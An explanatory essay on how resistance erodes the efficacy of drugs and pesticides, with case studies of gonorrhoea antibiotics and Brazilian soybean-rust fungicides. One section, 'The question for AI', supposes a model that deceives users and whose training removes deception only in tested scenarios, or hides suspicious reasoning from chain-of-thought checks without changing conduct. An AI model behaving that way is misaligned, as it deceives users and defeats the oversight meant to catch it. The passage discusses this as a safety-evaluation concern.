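# Resistance to Antimicrobials and Pesticides, and Whether AI Safety Findings Decay the Same Way

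## How a treatment can make its own evidence false

Antimicrobials are drugs used against bacteria, viruses, fungi and parasites, and pesticides are chemicals used against insects, weeds and crop diseases. Both can stop working when their targets develop resistance, a heritable trait that lets an organism survive a dose that kills susceptible members of its species. Resistance can appear quickly. *Case Studies in Ecology and Evolution* (Stratton, 2008) lists insecticides with the years they were introduced and first failed. Arsenic compounds lasted from 1880 to 1940, but DDT lasted seven years, carbaryl lasted four, and two of the products introduced in 1973 failed that same year.

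The tests that brought an insecticide into use may have been sound. It killed the pest, so farmers bought it. But their spraying killed the susceptible insects and left the resistant ones to breed, so after some years the test results described a population that no longer existed. People who test AI models for dangerous behaviour and then continue training them may have a similar problem.

### What an efficacy result states

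Efficacy is the share of infections a treatment cures, pests it kills, or disease it prevents under trial conditions. "The drug is 95% effective" means that a specific dose produced a specific outcome in 95% of cases, in a population sampled at a specific place and date. In everyday use, people probably omit the date first.

The dose and the outcome measured also matter, because resistance is often partial. Doctors treat malaria, for example, with a fast-acting artemisinin drug and a slower partner drug. Parasites resistant to the partner drug survive low concentrations of it but still die at high ones, as Masserey, Lee and colleagues (2022) explain in *The influence of biological, epidemiological, and treatment factors on the establishment*, a modelling study of how malaria parasites become resistant. Partial resistance to artemisinin slows the clearance of parasites from the blood without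 necessarily making the treatment fail. A trial that timed clearance would detect a change that a trial counting cures could miss, and both results could be correct.

### The conditions for selection

Selection pressure is any process that makes some variants leave more descendants than others, or makes some behaviours more probable than others. In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals differ, their differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in how well they do so. The population changes as long as all three hold.

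Lewontin pointed out that the conditions specify no mechanism of inheritance, genetic or otherwise, and don't require individuals to compete for anything scarce. His simplest example involves RNA molecules rather than living things. Spiegelman and his colleagues let the molecules copy themselves in a test tube with the help of an enzyme, and one mutant resisted a chemical that inhibits the copying. With the inhibitor present, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0, so the ratio of mutant to original doubled about every four minutes. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute and the ratio stayed the same. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls Lewontin's list perhaps the most commonly cited summary of natural selection and offers two reformulations, but the original is good enough for drugs and pesticides.

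Heavy use of a product meets only one of the conditions for resistance. According to a National Academies Press chapter on the evolution of resistance, American farmers treated the corn belt intensively with DDT for many years, but the corn borer showed no sign of resistance, while house flies in many areas became resistant. The corn borer may have had no resistant variants to select, though the contrast between the two insects does not prove this.

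### Where resistant organisms come from

*The evolutionary origins of pesticide resistance* (Hawkins, Bass and colleagues, 2018) compares the three main sources of resistant variants across insecticides, herbicides and fungicides.

Some resistant variants are in the population before anyone uses the product. They may have been harmless oddities or served another purpose. Aphids that feed on tobacco make large amounts of an enzyme that breaks down nicotine, and they also resist neonicotinoid insecticides, which are chemically related to nicotine. Botanists have found herbicide-resistance genes in dried museum specimens. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that herbicide resistance often starts from such existing variation.

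Other variants arise by mutation after the product comes into use. Resistance to fungicides usually arises this way, and a single change in one gene can stop the chemical from binding to its target. In insects, resistance has come both from new mutations and from variants that existed before the product was used.

The third source is another species. Bacteria readily pass genes to one another, often on plasmids (small loops of DNA separate from the chromosome), so one species can acquire resistance genes from others living nearby. This is rarer in other organisms, but house mice have acquired resistance to rat poison by interbreeding with the Algerian mouse.

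A variant that many individuals already carry can begin to spread with the first treatment. A new mutation must first occur, and it then starts as a single copy that can easily die out by chance, however useful it is. Masserey and colleagues therefore divide the evolution of drug resistance into mutation, establishment and spread, and treat establishment as largely a matter of chance. The arithmetic below covers only spread.

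Biologists generally assume that the treatment selects among organisms that already differ, rather than causing the mutations. The classic evidence is Luria and Delbrück's 1943 fluctuation test on bacteria. *Population Biology of Pesticide Resistance* (National Academies Press) cites it for the principle that mutations occur at random with respect to their usefulness. The assumption may have exceptions, because Hawkins and colleagues cite a few studies suggesting that some antibiotics and fungicides raise the mutation rate.

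### The arithmetic of spread

Suppose a population contains R resistant and S susceptible organisms, and let p be the resistant share, R/(R + S). The odds of resistance are R/S, which is the same as p/(1 − p). In one generation each resistant organism leaves on average some number of descendants, and each susceptible organism leaves some other number. The first number divided by the second is the relative fitness, w: the factor by which the resistant variant out-multiplies the susceptible one in each generation. So the odds multiply by w every generation, and after t generations

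odds after t generations = starting odds × w^t

Rearranging gives the time that any change takes:

t = ln(final odds / starting odds) / ln(w)

LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection* gives the standard derivation for organisms with a single copy of each gene. Only the ratio of the two fitnesses matters, so the resistant share can rise even while the whole population shrinks under treatment.

Average efficacy follows directly from p. If the treatment has efficacy E_S on susceptible organisms and E_R on resistant ones, then

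average efficacy = (1 − p) × E_S + p × E_R

Suppose a treatment works on 95% of susceptible organisms and 20% of resistant ones, w is 2, and one organism in a million is resistant at the start. That starting share is realistic for weeds, since Oregon State University Extension's *Herbicide-Resistance Basics* gives the initial share of resistant plants as between about one in 100,000 and less than one in a million.

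| Generation | Resistant share | Average efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 95.0% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 94.9% |
| 13 | 0.8% | 94.4% |
| 17 | 12% | 86.3% |
| 20 | 51% | 56.6% |
| 23 | 89% | 28.0% |
| 26 | 99% | 21.1% |

Resistant organisms reach 1% of the population after about 13 generations, when efficacy has fallen only from 95% to 94.25%. They reach 50% after about 20 generations, when efficacy is 57.5%. About two-thirds of the time to 50% resistance therefore passes before a practical trial could detect the decline. A conventional trial would need something like 14,000 subjects in each arm to distinguish 94.25% from 95%, and nobody runs a trial that large on a product that seems to be working.

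The odds have grown by the same factor in every generation, including those when little seemed to change. Barton (2016) plots the odds on a logarithmic scale, where they rise in a straight line. In his example, a variant with an advantage of only 1% per generation starts at one in 100,000. It takes well over a thousand generations to become common, then goes from 10% to 90% in fewer than 450. A treatment's collapse looks sudden partly because we track its efficacy instead of the odds.

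The number of generations the quiet period lasts depends on w, but its share of the time to the halfway point depends on how rare resistance was at the start, not on w. If one organism in a thousand is resistant when treatment begins, resistance reaches 1% after only a third of that time.

A w of 2 is also rather mild for a treatment this good. If farmers sprayed every pest once per generation, 5% of the susceptible pests and 80% of the resistant ones would survive, w would be 16, and half the population would be resistant after five generations. A w of 2 corresponds to spraying about 59% of the population, assuming that survivors of both kinds breed equally well. (This is one reason why farmers sometimes keep a refuge, an untreated area where susceptible pests survive and mate with resistant ones.)

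The calculation leaves out a good deal. National Academies Press warns against treating fitness as constant or estimating it from the kill rate alone, because fitness varies with dose, life stage, season and population density. Resistance also spreads more slowly when susceptible migrants arrive from untreated land or, in species with two copies of each gene, when an organism needs two resistant copies to survive. These factors change the timetable, sometimes greatly, but a rare variant with a steady advantage will still be rare for most of its rise.

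In one real case, a macaque was infected with SHIV, a hybrid of the monkey and human immunodeficiency viruses. Twelve weeks later, researchers began treating it with a drug against the enzyme that the virus uses to copy its genes. The amount of virus in the blood fell, then rebounded. The resistant mutant was undetectable in week 13, made up about 65% of the virus in week 16 and had taken over by week 20. LibreTexts has an exercise on estimating the mutant's advantage, which assumes one viral generation a day, an effective population of 150,000 and a single mutant copy at the start of treatment. Under these assumptions, the mutant's odds rose from 1 in 150,000 to nearly 2 to 1 in 28 generations, which gives a w of about 1.6. The single copy is a guess. *A spatio-temporal assessment of simian/human immunodeficiency virus (SHIV) evolution*, the study behind the example, similarly assumes that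 resistant virus had established itself before the first dose.

Field data on weeds are less clear. In the first years of selection a few plants survive each spraying, and farmers may blame the weather or a badly set sprayer. HRAC, the herbicide industry's committee on resistance, says in *Monitoring & Mitigation* that the question of resistance may not arise until 30–40% of the weeds are resistant. The worked example reaches that level in generation 19, one generation before the halfway point.

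Testing individual organisms gives much earlier warning than testing the treatment. Guedes (2017) describes using a diagnostic dose to measure the share of resistant insects in a population, and breeding tests to detect resistance at low frequency. When 1% of insects are resistant, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one resistant insect, but 300 insects are far too few to detect a drop in efficacy of three-quarters of a percentage point. After two or three such surveys, a straight line through the log odds of the resistant share gives a rough forecast. Epidemiologists do this with competing lineages of the COVID-19 virus. *The Canadian VirusSeq Data Portal and Duotang* estimates each lineage's daily advantage from the slope of its log odds. At a slope of 0.1 per day, a lineage goes from 10% to 90% in 44 days.

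### Fitness cost, and what happens when treatment stops

Resistance may reduce growth or reproduction in the absence of treatment, a loss biologists call a fitness cost. An enzyme that no longer binds a drug may also work less well at its ordinary function, and a pump that expels poison uses energy. Resistance with a fitness cost has a w above 1 during treatment but below 1 without it, so by the same formula it becomes rarer once treatment stops.

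The fitness cost of resistance varies a lot. *The fitness costs of antibiotic resistance mutations* (Melnyk, Wong and Kassen, 2014) pooled studies of single mutations and found that they generally reduced fitness, although the average cost was zero for several classes of drug and several species of bacteria. Resistance on plasmids seems to reduce fitness less. *The genetic basis of the fitness costs of antimicrobial resistance* (Vogwill and MacLean, 2014) found a smaller average cost for plasmids than for mutations in the chromosome, and *The fitness cost of horizontally transferred and mutational antimicrobial resistance* (Vanacker, Lenuzza and Rasigade, 2023) reached a similar result from 46 studies of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. The two analyses presumably share some data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

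The fitness cost of resistance can be hard to measure even for one drug. The antibiotic nitrofurantoin has stayed useful for an unusually long time, and a fitness cost is one possible explanation. *Insights into durability against resistance from the antibiotic nitrofurantoin* reviews the measurements. One study found that resistant bacteria from patients grew 2–10% more slowly, but the difference was not statistically significant. An earlier study found an average reduction of 6%. In laboratory competition the fitness cost reached 10%, and further mutations then reduced it. All of these measurements were made in the laboratory rather than in infected patients.

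A fitness disadvantage of this size reverses resistance very slowly. Suppose that in the worked example everyone stops using the treatment when half the organisms are resistant, and that resistant organisms have a 6% fitness disadvantage per generation, so that w is 0.94. The resistant share then takes about 74 generations to fall to 1%, and more than 220 to return to one in a million, although it rose from there to half in 20. A trial when the share is 1% would measure an efficacy of 94%, which looks like a full recovery, but if use resumed, half the population would be resistant again in under seven generations.

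*Population Biology of Pesticide Resistance* came to the same conclusion in 1986. Its list of folklore and dogma includes the belief that susceptibility will return when spraying stops, and it says that recovery may in many cases take an effectively indefinite time. One reason is that selection against resistance is weak. Another is that while resistant organisms are common, any further mutation that reduces the disadvantage of resistance will spread among them, as happened in the nitrofurantoin experiments. In some of the few field studies available at the time, resistance declined fairly quickly after use stopped, and in others it hardly changed.

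### Other reasons why a result stops holding

Selection-driven decay occurs when acting on a finding changes the population it describes, so that the finding is no longer valid. A treatment can also disappoint because the original result was wrong. A drug with a true cure rate of 85% will cure 38 or more of 40 patients in about one trial in twenty, giving an observed cure rate of at least 95%. If a larger trial later finds 85%, the drug will appear to have become less effective, though neither the drug nor the microbe has changed.

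In other cases the result was right, but the population changed for reasons unrelated to the treatment. The patients who now catch the infection may be older and sicker than those in the trial. A weed species that always tolerated the herbicide may move north as the climate warms and replace the species the trial measured. Average efficacy falls in both cases, and would have fallen even if nobody had used the product. This gives a test that is usable at least in principle. If the finding would have stopped holding whether or not anyone acted on it, the cause is not selection by the treatment.

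A second trial can show that a treatment now works less well, but not whether the original result was wrong or the organisms have changed. To find out, investigators can test stored samples of the original organism. If the treatment still kills those at the old rate, the original result was probably right and the organisms have changed. Hawkins and colleagues describe two other methods, each with a problem. One is to compare treated areas with untreated ones, but pests travel, so resistance genes also turn up in places where nobody has sprayed. The other is to look for an unusually uniform region in the genome, because when a new resistance mutation spreads fast, the DNA around it spreads too. But a population founded by a few migrants also has uniform DNA, so investigators have to check whether the uniformity is confined to the region around the resistance gene.

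Some cases are hard to classify. The mould *Aspergillus fumigatus* lives in soil and can infect people, and doctors treat it with azole drugs. They have found resistant infections in patients who had never taken an azole. One suspected cause is that farmers spray related azoles on crops, which could select for resistant mould, though Hawkins and colleagues considered the question open in 2018. If the suspicion is right, selection on farms weakened the clinical evidence, and doctors could not have prevented this by prescribing more carefully.

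### The question for AI

Developers of AI models also act on test results, often by training the model further. Much of this training is reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a model's behaviours more probable when they earn reward and less probable when they do not. Like an efficacy result, a safety finding is implicitly dated, since it describes one model at one stage of training and may not hold for that model's successor. Suppose a test shows that a model deceives its users in certain scenarios, and the developer then penalises deception in similar scenarios. A better score afterwards could mean that the successor deceives less in general, or only that it deceives less in scenarios like those tested. One safeguard is a held-out test, whose scenarios and scores the developer keeps out of training. People also check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers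 or acts, for signs of misbehaviour. Training that penalises suspicious reasoning might remove those signs without changing the model's conduct. None of this establishes that safety findings decay as efficacy results do. Lewontin's conditions leave that possibility open because they specify no mechanism of inheritance, but whether the arithmetic of odds applies to a model in training as it does to weeds depends on details of training that have no counterpart in a sprayed field.

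## Gonorrhoea: one drug after another lost to resistance

The bacterium *Neisseria gonorrhoeae* causes gonorrhoea, a sexually transmitted infection of the urethra, cervix, rectum or throat. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that there were 82.4 million new cases among people aged 15 to 49 in 2020. For about ninety years, doctors have been replacing the drugs they use to treat it. *Zoliflodacin versus ceftriaxone plus azithromycin for treatment of uncomplicated urogenital gonorrhoea* (Luckey, Balasegaram and colleagues, 2026), a trial of a new drug, reports that the bacterium has developed resistance to every class of antibiotic previously or currently used against it.

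### From sulfonamides to ceftriaxone

Sulfonamides came into use in 1936, but resistance had made them mostly useless by 1945, according to *Cephalosporin Resistance in Neisseria gonorrhoeae*. *Sexually Transmitted Neisseria gonorrhoeae Infections* explains that mutations in a single gene, *folP*, made the drugs bind less tightly to the enzyme they block. A Danish collection of isolates (bacteria grown from individual patients' samples) goes back to 1928, so researchers can check that the bacteria themselves changed. *Genomic evolution of Neisseria gonorrhoeae since the preantibiotic era (1928–2013)* reports that nearly 10% of the isolates from the 1940s tolerated high concentrations of a sulfonamide, and that none from before the 1950s resisted penicillin.

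Penicillin lasted much longer. Reports of resistant strains date from 1946, yet it remained the treatment of choice until the early 1980s, according to *Molecular epidemiological and antimicrobial-resistant mechanisms analysis of prolonged Neisseria gonorrhoeae collection*. Doctors kept it effective partly by raising the dose. Doctors also began using tetracycline in the 1960s, but it too lost much of its value. In Luckey and colleagues' trial, which enrolled most of its patients in South Africa and Thailand between 2019 and 2023, 92–100% of isolates were resistant to tetracycline, depending on the site of infection.

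By the mid- to late 1980s doctors preferred fluoroquinolones such as ciprofloxacin for penicillin-resistant infections. Ciprofloxacin-resistant strains became noticeably more common in Japan after 1992. In China, the pooled resistance rate was 93.8% in 2003 and stayed above 90% until at least 2012, according to *Antimicrobial resistance in Neisseria gonorrhoeae in China*. Cure rates fell too. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on trial design, *Uncomplicated Gonorrhea* (2015), cites a Philippine trial published in 2001 in which ciprofloxacin cured 62% of women with gonorrhoea of the cervix, while cefixime, an oral cephalosporin, cured 89%.

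In 2012, because of resistance, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped recommending cefixime and other oral cephalosporins for gonorrhoea. That left ceftriaxone, an injected cephalosporin. Guidelines paired it with azithromycin for a time, but azithromycin resistance was rising, and many now recommend ceftriaxone alone. A ceftriaxone-resistant strain, FC428, was detected in Japan in 2015, and laboratories have since found similar strains in several countries, including China and the United States, according to *New Trends in Sexually Transmitted Infections Among Adolescents and Young People*.

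### Gradual and sudden loss

Gonorrhoea became resistant to ciprofloxacin in steps. The drug attacks two enzymes that the bacterium needs to copy its DNA, and resistance comes mainly from mutations in GyrA, which is part of one enzyme, and ParC, which is part of the other. *In vitro activity of gepotidacin against baseline Neisseria gonorrhoeae phenotypes and genotypes* (Jakielaszek, Flight and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of 408 isolates from the EAGLE-1 trial. More than 200 had mutations in both GyrA and ParC. About 30 had a mutation in GyrA alone, but no more than four had one in ParC alone, which suggests that the GyrA mutation usually comes first.

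Resistance that builds up in steps is only partial at first, so raising the dose keeps the drug working for longer. This is how penicillin lasted until the 1980s. Mutations in *penA* and other chromosomal genes each let the bacterium tolerate a little more penicillin, and doctors responded by raising the dose.

In 1976, strains appeared that carried a plasmid with the gene for penicillinase, an enzyme that breaks down penicillin. A bacterium that received the plasmid became strongly resistant in one step and could pass the plasmid to others. Raising the dose now helped little, because the enzyme destroyed the extra penicillin too. Penicillinase-producing strains spread rapidly between countries, and by the 1980s many places had switched to other drugs. *Neisseria gonorrhoeae*, a 2026 review, attributes the widespread penicillin resistance of the 1970s to both mechanisms.

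Both seem to have affected the EAGLE-1 isolates, which doctors collected about four decades after penicillin stopped being the first-choice treatment. Only 2.5% were fully susceptible to penicillin, 81% were intermediate and 17% were resistant. Stopping penicillin treatment for gonorrhoea doesn't end selection for resistance, since the same people take penicillins for other infections.

### Where "resistant" begins

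Laboratories measure resistance as a minimum inhibitory concentration (MIC), the lowest concentration of a drug that stops an isolate from growing. They usually test a series of concentrations, each double the one before. A committee sets a clinical breakpoint, the MIC above which it classes a strain as resistant, by judging the highest MIC at which a normal dose can be expected to work.

Committees can set different breakpoints for the same drug. For ceftriaxone, the US-based Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute uses 0.25 micrograms per millilitre and its European counterpart uses 0.125. In Luckey and colleagues' trial, one isolate from before treatment was resistant to ceftriaxone by the American breakpoint, and four were by the European one. Reports of a resistance rate should therefore state the breakpoint as well as the place and date. The rate can also stay at zero for years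 while MICs rise towards the breakpoint, which is a reason for surveillance programmes to report the MICs themselves.

WHO runs a global surveillance programme for gonorrhoea and an enhanced version in selected countries. In Cambodia in 2022, the enhanced programme found that 32% of isolates resisted either azithromycin or cephalosporins like ceftriaxone, and 7% resisted both. In Viet Nam in 2023, 27% resisted ceftriaxone.

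### Why 5% is enough to drop a drug

WHO and the CDC recommend changing the treatment once more than 5% of strains resist it, even though a drug at that threshold still works against 19 in 20 strains.

But doctors usually give a single dose at the first visit, before a laboratory can identify the strain, so nearly every patient with a resistant strain receives the wrong drug. Some of these patients feel better anyway. The FDA cites a study in which symptoms went away even though resistant bacteria had survived the treatment. Such patients have no reason to come back and may infect others with the resistant strain.

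The threshold also has to allow for resistance growing during the time it takes to run surveys and write new guidelines. If the odds of resistance double each generation, as in the earlier worked example, resistance goes from 5% to half of all strains in just over four generations. Small surveys are also imprecise. *Antimicrobial resistance and Neisseria gonorrhoeae multiantigen sequence typing (NG-MAST) genotypes* reports on 100 isolates from Karachi. In a sample of that size, five resistant isolates would be compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 11%. A health ministry that waited for clear proof of 5% could easily be acting when the true rate was already 10%.

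The rule assumes that another drug is ready. In 2023, ceftriaxone resistance in Viet Nam was more than five times the threshold, but ceftriaxone was the only drug left for routine first-line use on its own. Each switch also exposes the next drug to selection for resistance, so a low threshold uses up the available drugs faster.

### Zoliflodacin and gepotidacin

The FDA approved two new oral drugs for gonorrhoea in December 2025, gepotidacin on the 11th and zoliflodacin on the 12th, as Bloomberg Government's *FDA Approves Nuzolvence, Blujepa to Treat Gonorrhea* (2025) and CIDRAP's *FDA approves 2 new oral gonorrhea antibiotics* reported. A large trial had compared each drug with ceftriaxone plus azithromycin. In both trials, patients knew which treatment they were getting, and the main measure was whether bacteria still grew in samples taken from the urethra or cervix about a week later.

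| | Zoliflodacin | Gepotidacin (EAGLE-1) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients randomised | 930, two-thirds to the new drug | 628, half to the new drug |
| Countries | Belgium, Netherlands, South Africa, Thailand, US | Australia, Germany, Mexico, Spain, UK, US |
| Dose | 3 g once | 3 g twice, 10–12 hours apart |
| Cured by the new drug | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| Cured by ceftriaxone plus azithromycin | 96.2% | 91.2% |
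| Difference (95% confidence interval) | 5.3 points worse (1.4 to 8.6) | about zero after adjustment (−5.6 to 5.5) |
| Cured, leaving out missed tests or protocol breaches | 96.8% against 100% | 100% against 100% |

Ceftriaxone plus azithromycin, the comparator in both trials, had an apparent cure rate of 91% in EAGLE-1 and 96% in the other trial. Resistance does not appear to explain the difference, since neither trial found any bacteria persisting at the urogenital site after this treatment. The main analyses counted patients without a usable test result as failures, and EAGLE-1 evidently had more such patients.

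Lack of a usable test result also accounts for 31 of zoliflodacin's 46 failures. The other 15 patients still had the bacterium, compared with none of the 238 in the comparator group. Luckey and colleagues suggest that the comparator group's azithromycin, which stays in the body for a long time, may have protected some patients from reinfection. But *Management and prevention of Neisseria meningitidis and Neisseria gonorrhoeae infections* reports a similar gap in a smaller phase 2 study, where zoliflodacin cured 96% of patients and ceftriaxone alone cured 100%. So zoliflodacin is probably slightly less effective than ceftriaxone against strains that ceftriaxone can kill.

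Luckey and colleagues found no notable rise in zoliflodacin MICs between the start of treatment and the follow-up test, which they take as evidence that resistance did not develop during the trial. That inference is reasonable, but fifteen persistent infections after a single dose are a very small sample for detecting a rare mutation. In laboratory experiments, single mutations in GyrB, the protein zoliflodacin targets, have already raised the MIC.

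Gepotidacin blocks the same two enzymes as ciprofloxacin, though at a different site. It inhibits both about equally, so a mutation in only one of them should make little difference. By FDA's breakpoints, 404 of the 408 EAGLE-1 isolates were susceptible and four were intermediate. But all four intermediate isolates were among the 47 that carried a ParC mutation called D86N. Another 20 of the 47 had an MIC of 1 microgram per millilitre, the highest value that counts as susceptible. Only six of the other 361 isolates had an MIC that high.

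Jakielaszek and colleagues, who all work for gepotidacin's manufacturer GSK, describe the drug's activity against D86N strains as generally consistent with the rest, since 91.5% of them were susceptible. But one more doubling of the MICs would move 20 more isolates out of the susceptible class. D86N also lies in the region where fluoroquinolone resistance arises, so past use of ciprofloxacin, which doctors gave up years ago, may have selected for it and brought the bacteria closer to gepotidacin resistance.

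The FDA approved gepotidacin only for patients with few or no other options, because safety data were limited. The restriction may incidentally slow resistance by keeping use low.

### How a new drug inherits an old result

Both trials were non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is worse than an established one by no more than a set margin. The new drug passes if

cure rate of comparator − cure rate of new drug < margin

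holds even at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. Investigators choose this design when withholding an effective treatment would be unethical. The price is that no patient goes untreated, so the trial cannot measure how much good the comparator did. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) explains that investigators have to estimate this from earlier trials and assume that it still holds. Statisticians call this the constancy assumption. If the comparator had no effect in the new trial, even a very small difference between the two drugs is no evidence that the new one works.

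Suppose earlier trials showed that a comparator cured 95% of patients, but resistance has since cut this to 70%. A company tests a new drug against it with a 10-point margin and 700 patients in each arm. The comparator cures 490 of them (70%) and the new drug 455 (65%). The difference is 5 points, with a confidence interval from about 0.1 to 9.9, so the new drug passes. Anyone who still believes the 95% figure will infer that the new drug cures at least 85% of patients, when it cures 65% and is probably worse even than the weakened comparator.

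A careful reader of this trial would see the 70% and ask what had happened. This check works when few patients recover without treatment. It works less well for gonorrhoea of the throat, where old studies found that the bacterium had disappeared from about half of untreated patients by the seventh day, so a comparator that no longer worked might still appear to cure half the patients. EMA, the European medicines regulator, distinguishes in a draft guideline between showing that a drug beats a hypothetical placebo and showing that it is non-inferior to a comparator. The 65% drug would meet both standards for urethral infection, though patients might reasonably have expected a higher cure rate.

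FDA's margin for gonorrhoea is itself based partly on a trial of a drug that resistance had weakened. To estimate how much an effective treatment achieves, the agency looked for trials that had compared one with a weaker treatment, and found three. Two had compared a high dose with a low one. In the third, the Philippine trial, the weaker treatment was ciprofloxacin, to which the bacterium had become resistant. In the pooled results, effective treatment had an advantage of 21.3 points, with a lower confidence limit of 11.9. FDA used the 11.9 as a cautious estimate of the whole effect and supported a margin of 10. Luckey and colleagues raised their margin to 12 points during their trial, after an analysis that did not reveal which patients had received which drug. Twelve is slightly more than FDA's cautious estimate of the whole effect, but the change did not affect the result, because zoliflodacin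 would also have passed at 10.

A treatment's effect may well not stay constant, even without resistance. *An investigation of the constancy of effect in Cochrane systematic reviews* (Duro, Julious and Ren, 2022) examined 236 meta-analyses containing 2,489 placebo-controlled trials from many branches of medicine. In 58.5% of the meta-analyses, later trials tended to find smaller effects. The latest trial's effect was an estimated 12% smaller than the pooled result of earlier trials. Few of these treatments were antimicrobials, so resistance can't be the main reason. Patients given placebos did better over time, and early trials with lucky results are more likely to be published and followed up. The average trend was weak, and the 12% may be partly a statistical artefact, because a noisy estimate that is high tends to overpredict the next one. Resistance would further reduce the effect of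 antimicrobials.

The loss can also build up from one trial to the next if each new drug becomes the comparator for its successor. In an example from the trade magazine Drug Discovery and Development, the first drug cures 80% of patients and each successor is about a tenth less effective. The fourth drug then cures 58% and the fourteenth probably does nothing useful, although each was non-inferior to the one before it. This is a worst case, and a long run of such drugs is very unlikely, because a drug that is worse by the full margin has only about one chance in 40 of passing a properly run trial. A milder version is plausible because resistance can make the comparator less effective between trials, even if no one has approved a worse drug.

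Developers have so far mostly tested new gonorrhoea drugs against ceftriaxone rather than against one another. Ceftriaxone still works, so it is hard to match. Neither solithromycin nor delafloxacin proved non-inferior to ceftriaxone-based treatment within a 10-point margin, and the older drugs gentamicin and fosfomycin did not succeed against ceftriaxone either.

### What the safeguards cost

The FDA wants the comparator to be a drug that authoritative bodies currently recommend, which in principle rules out one that resistance has already made ineffective. Investigators can also exclude patients whose strains resist the comparator. The main analysis of EAGLE-1 included only patients with ceftriaxone-susceptible strains, and Luckey and colleagues excluded anyone whose strain resisted both ceftriaxone and azithromycin. Without these patients, the comparator should do about as well as it did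 in the older trials, which makes constancy more believable.

All 408 EAGLE-1 isolates were susceptible to ceftriaxone because the analysis excluded patients with any other strain, so this figure doesn't show how common resistance is. More seriously, the exclusion applies to the patients who most need a new drug, those with ceftriaxone-resistant infections. Luckey and colleagues found no urogenital strain resistant to ceftriaxone by the American breakpoint. The exclusion therefore hardly mattered in their trial, but the lack of resistant strains also means that the trial has almost no direct evidence on such infections. The evidence for giving zoliflodacin to a patient in Viet Nam whose strain resists ceftriaxone comes mostly from the laboratory, where the drug stops such strains from growing. That is a good reason to expect it to work, but nobody has tested it in a trial of such patients.

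FDA also suggests label wording that would limit a drug's approved use to gonorrhoea "caused by susceptible strains". Resistance can't make such a claim out of date, since it would stay true even if only one strain in a hundred were still susceptible. But a doctor who treats before the laboratory results arrive doesn't know whether the patient's strain is susceptible and has to rely on surveillance.

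The same problem affects drugs for hospital infections. Moja, Abbas and colleagues (2025), in *Reserve antibiotics*, reviewed 19 phase 3 trials of antibiotics that WHO wants doctors to hold back for highly resistant bacteria. Fourteen did not specifically enrol patients with such resistant infections. Including resistant strains can mislead in the other direction. One of the trials compared a new combination, ceftolozane-tazobactam, with levofloxacin, a fluoroquinolone, for urinary infections. About 27% of the bacteria were resistant to levofloxacin and 3% to the new drug, so the new drug was almost certain to look better. Doctors in places where fluoroquinolone resistance is common would not have chosen levofloxacin.

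A trial can instead enrol only patients with resistant infections and compare the new drug with the best treatment still available. Four of the 19 trials required a confirmed resistant infection. They had between 39 and 152 patients each, and none was designed to test a formal hypothesis. The smallest stopped early because enrolment was too slow.

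## Soybean rust in Brazil: a decline measured in yearly field trials

Researchers have run much the same field trial of the fungicides Brazilian farmers use against soybean rust every season since 2003–04, with unsprayed plots beside the sprayed ones. This lets them measure the fungicides' decline directly, whereas for gonorrhoea drugs they have to piece it together from trials run years apart in different countries.

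The fungus *Phakopsora pachyrhizi* causes soybean rust, which kills leaf tissue and makes plants drop their leaves early. A severe epidemic can reduce the harvest by up to 78%. The disease reached Brazil by 2001. The fungus's spores travel on the wind and survive all year, and few soybean varieties resist it, so farmers depend on three classes of fungicide. Azoles block an enzyme the fungus needs to build its cell membranes. Strobilurins and SDHIs (succinate dehydrogenase inhibitors) block different steps of its respiration. Farmers began using SDHIs around 2013.

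### Ten seasons of the same trial

Dalla Lana, Paul and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-Analytic Modeling of the Decline in Performance of Fungicides*, pooled 250 of these trials from 12 states, covering the seasons from 2004–05 to 2013–14. In each trial, researchers planted a susceptible variety in small plots, four for each treatment. They planted late so that spores from earlier crops would reach the plots. Most trials used two sprays. When the seeds had filled the pods, they estimated the diseased share of the leaf area, counting fallen leaves as fully diseased. They later weighed the harvest.

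The trials had tested 58 treatments. Dalla Lana and colleagues kept the seven with at least four seasons of data, including the last season. These were three single fungicides and four mixtures of an azole with a strobilurin. They measured control as the percentage by which a product reduced rust compared with the unsprayed plots. Because not every trial included every product, they used a network meta-analysis, which links trials through the treatments they share. Over the ten seasons, control averaged 56–62% for the single fungicides and 77–84% for the mixtures.

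They then added the year as a predictor, which makes the analysis a meta-regression. For each product,

ln(rust on sprayed plots / rust on unsprayed plots) = a + b × years since first tested

A positive b means the product controls rust less well each year. For tebuconazole, an azole, a was −1.518 and b was 0.147. In its first season, sprayed plots therefore had e^−1.518, or 22%, as much rust as unsprayed plots, which is 78% control. The ratio then grew by a factor of e^0.147, or about 1.16, each year. Nine years later it was 0.82, so control had fallen to 18%. The same calculation gives the other figures in the table.

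| Fungicide | First season | Control of rust, first season and 2013–14 | Yearly growth of the rust ratio (95% confidence interval) | Gain in yield, first season and 2013–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tebuconazole | 2004–05 | 78%, 18% | 16% (13 to 19) | 54%, 8% |
| Cyproconazole | 2005–06 | 62%, 39% | 6% (3 to 9) | 39%, 15% |
| Azoxystrobin | 2006–07 | 70%, 40% | 11% (7 to 15) | 41%, 14% |
| Azoxystrobin + cyproconazole | 2004–05 | 88%, 62% | 14% (9 to 19) | 70%, 30% |
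| Pyraclostrobin + epoxiconazole | 2006–07 | 84%, 58% | 15% (9 to 20) | 61%, 25% |
| Picoxystrobin + cyproconazole | 2007–08 | 82%, 68% | 10% (5 to 16) | 55%, 32% |
| Trifloxystrobin + prothioconazole | 2008–09 | 80%, 77% | 3% (−3 to 9) | 56%, 46% |

(The paper's abstract mixes up tebuconazole's control and yield figures. Its results section and coefficients agree with the table.)

Six of the seven products declined significantly in both control and yield. The seventh, trifloxystrobin + prothioconazole, did not, but its interval includes losses of up to 9% a year.

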